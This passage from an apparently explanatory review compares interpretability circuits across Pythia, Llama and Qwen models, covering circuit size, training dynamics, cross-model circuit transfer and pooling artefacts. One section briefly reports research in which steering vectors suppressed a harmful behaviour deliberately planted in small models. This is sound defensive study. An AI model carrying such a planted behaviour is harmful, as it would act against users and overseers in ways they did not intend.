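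Circuit size was less consistent. Larger models tended to have circuits with more nodes, and the correlation between model size and node count was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for the greater-than task did. The node counts were also averages over all checkpoints, including those from before a model had learned the task.

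Even the order of sizes can depend on whether one counts parts or percentages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to find circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. The last column below multiplies its two reported figures:

| Model | Edges in the model | Average share in the circuit | Approximate edges in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 400 |
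| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,400 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,500 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 900 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,300 |

Pythia-410M's circuit has almost four times as many edges as Pythia-1B's, but it contains only half as large a percentage of the edges in the model's full graph. Pythia-1B has more weights but fewer layers and heads, so its full graph is much smaller.

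### A grammatical circuit that thins out during training

Yao and colleagues' final circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B has 18 neurons and one attention head. They also studied how agreement develops during training by comparing checkpoints of Pythia-1B and of ten Pythia-410M models with different random initial weights. Up to step 512 of 143,000, the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. The median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training.

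The circuit shrank while behaviour stayed roughly constant. At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the neurons at the subject's position and counted how many they needed to meet two conditions. Averaging out those neurons had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and copying their activations from a sentence with the opposite subject had to move the preference at least halfway to that sentence's value. The number of neurons generally fell until about the middle of training and then levelled off.

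The count declined unevenly. In Pythia-1B, it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These figures are rough, because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. In two of the Pythia-410M runs, the count rose sharply late in training, when the training loss also spiked.

The attention heads in the circuit also changed during training. At first, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried the subject's number to the verb in Pythia-1B, but by step 18,000 head 13.7 had become the most important. Many of the neurons that had fed head 15.7 gradually switched to feeding 13.7. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

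Yao and colleagues compare this to grokking, where a sparser solution also replaces an earlier one. But grokking makes a network much better on unseen questions, whereas these models were already accurate before their circuits thinned. The researchers suggest that the early, diffuse circuit acts as a scaffold for the later one, but they haven't tested this.

Their result is consistent with the finding of Tigges and colleagues that circuit size shows no clear trend during training. Tigges and colleagues counted a whole MLP layer as one node, so their count would be the same whether 400 or 40 of the layer's neurons mattered.

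### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If models of different sizes share an algorithm, a small model's circuit might help researchers find the corresponding circuit in a large one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to learn this correspondence. They began with an importance score for every head and MLP layer in the small model, collected in a vector $s_S$. A trained matrix $W$ converts these into scores for the large model, and the function $\sigma$ turns each score into a mask value between 0 and 1:

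$$m = \sigma(s_S W)$$

As in ordinary mask learning, each mask value blends a node's clean and corrupted activations. Training adjusts $W$ so that the masked large model reproduces its normal predictions while keeping as few nodes as possible. For Llama-3 models, $W$ connects the 528 nodes of the 1-billion-weight model to the 700 nodes of the 3-billion-weight model.

In the strictest test, they trained $W$ on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth. The scores below are areas under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. An untrained random $W$ scores 0.25 on every task. ARC is a set of school science questions.

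| Task in Llama-3 3B | Direct search | Predicted from the 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| ARC, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| ARC, challenge | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The predictions were better than random on all six tasks. They also depended on the small model's circuit. When Shao and colleagues shuffled the circuit's scores, the result for multiple choice fell from 0.48 to 0.27. For Mary-and-John it fell only from 0.31 to 0.28, so there was little to transfer on that task. Outperforming the direct search means less on three of the tasks, because the direct search was barely better than random there.

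Larger gaps in size and a different model family gave worse results. Shao and colleagues report recovery as the predicted score divided by the direct one, which gives credit for the score a random $W$ would get. Subtracting the random score from both gives a fairer measure:

$$\frac{\text{predicted} - \text{random}}{\text{direct} - \text{random}}$$

These are the results for multiple choice, using the best of their training set-ups for each pair:

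| Models | Direct | Predicted | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.47 | 0.48 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 1.02 | 0.51 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 1.02 | 0.46 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 1.07 | 0.30 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 1.13 | 0.37 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 1.13 | 0.33 | 29% | 6% |

In the Llama models, the predicted circuits scored about the same for the 3B and 8B targets. Recovery fell because the direct search did twice as well in the 8B model as in the 3B model. This result also counts against the researchers' suggestion that predictions can beat direct searches because the scores they rely on in direct searches become less reliable in larger models.

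Training $W$ still requires many runs of the large model, so the method saves work only if researchers reuse $W$ for many tasks. For now, the method gives a rough first guess for closely related models.

### How pooling models creates a correlation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether a model copies common and rare words with different circuits. It covers the five Pythia models in the table above under five conditions, four bands of word frequency and one mixed condition. Three searches for each combination of model and condition produced 75 circuits.

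Nearly all of the apparent difference between the bands' circuits in Pythia-1.4B came from variation between runs of the search. Two circuits from different bands shared an average of 37% of their combined edges, while two from the same band shared only 39%. Edges that the search selected in only one condition also weren't specialised. Adding them to the edges common to all conditions helped with the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as with their own.

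Differences between models accounted for 92.3% of the variance in measures of how well the circuits performed, while differences between frequency bands accounted for 3.4%. Across all the models, circuits that kept a larger percentage of the model's edges also had a larger percentage of edges common to every condition, with a correlation of 0.96, but the average correlation within single models was 0.01.

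An invented dataset shows how this can happen. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of the model's edges that are in the circuit, and the second is the percentage of the circuit's edges that are shared across all conditions.

| Invented data | Rare words | Medium | Common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 31, 72 | 30, 70 | 29, 72 |
| Medium model | 13, 51 | 12, 48 | 11, 51 |
| Large model | 5, 30 | 4, 33 | 3, 30 |

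Within each model, the largest and smallest circuits have the same generality, so the correlation between size and generality is exactly zero. Pooling all nine circuits gives a correlation of 0.98, because the small model has high values of both and the large model has low values of both. Differences between models account for 99% of the variance in generality, and word frequency accounts for less than 0.1%. Someone who saw only the pooled data might wrongly conclude that enlarging a circuit makes it more general. Calculating the correlation separately for each model, or subtracting each model's averages before pooling, avoids this mistake.

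The 92.3% doesn't show that size itself causes the differences, because the five Pythia models also differ in their number of layers and heads and in how well they do the task. Pythia-70M copied only 30% to 67% of the sequences correctly, depending on the frequency band, while the others copied at least 92.9%. The researchers think this baseline accuracy is probably the main cause, but five models are too few to separate its effect from those of the other factors.

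### The case for studying small models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that governments should require AI companies to release a small counterpart of each leading model. The small model would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights and be trained on the same data, as well as on the large model's outputs. Outside researchers could develop safety and interpretability methods on the small model and apply them to the large one.

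Steering vectors are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. In one experiment, a vector from a model with 0.5 billion weights suppressed a planted harmful behaviour in that model. A small trained network then translated the vector for use in models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, where it cut the rate of the behaviour from nearly 100% to below 5%. Upadhyay and colleagues explain such results by proposing that models tend to develop similar representations when they learn from similar data.

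The case for using small models to study circuits in large ones is strongest if the small model only has to supply a hypothesis. Researchers could find an algorithm in the small model, where searching takes less compute, and then test for it in the large model with a few targeted interventions. If the large model works differently, the test should fail, and the researchers will have wasted some effort but not formed a false belief. Some mechanisms are already known to appear in both small and large models. Induction heads appear in models ranging from two layers to 13 billion weights, and both grokked networks and language models add by combining features with several different periods.

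However, studying a small model can't suggest a mechanism that the model lacks. The 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla couldn't match answers to letters, and a 5% limit would allow only 3.5 billion weights. But Lieberum and colleagues suspect it failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data. If so, a small model trained on the large one's answers might acquire the skill.

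The steering experiments are also only indirect evidence about circuits, because two models can represent a concept along corresponding directions but compute it differently. The largest step in size they tested was a factor of eight, whereas the proposal depends on findings carrying over to models 20 to 200 times as large.

### What must match before a comparison

Five things should be the same, or the researcher should show that they don't affect the result:

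- The task. Both models need the same prompts and must be able to answer them. A circuit from a model that is guessing isn't a smaller version of anything.
- The unit. Heads, neurons and learned features give different counts, and a count of whole layers can hide changes inside them.
- The ablation. In Pythia-410M, adding the edges specific to one condition raised accuracy on that condition by 45 percentage points when activations from corrupted prompts replaced the excluded ones. With zeros as replacements, it raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.
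- The score. A test can keep only the selected edges, or every outgoing edge of the nodes they start from. For the edges common to all conditions, the second, more lenient test raised accuracy by 22 points in Pythia-70M and 85 in Pythia-1.4B, so it flatters the larger model. The target matters too, since a circuit that must preserve 80% of a behaviour will usually be larger than one that must preserve 50%.
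- The baseline. Random circuits of the same size show what score is possible by chance, and repeated searches in one model show how much two circuits differ when nothing else has changed.

All five affect whether one circuit can be called larger than another. Repeated searches are especially important for claiming that two models share components, such as heads with the same role, because a single search may find only one of several interchangeable components.

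Evidence from circuits described in different units can still support the claim that two models share an algorithm, if similar interventions have similar effects. For example, researchers found the same two-step reasoning, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and in the transcoder features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. But this doesn't justify comparing the number of neurons in one circuit with the number of features in the other.
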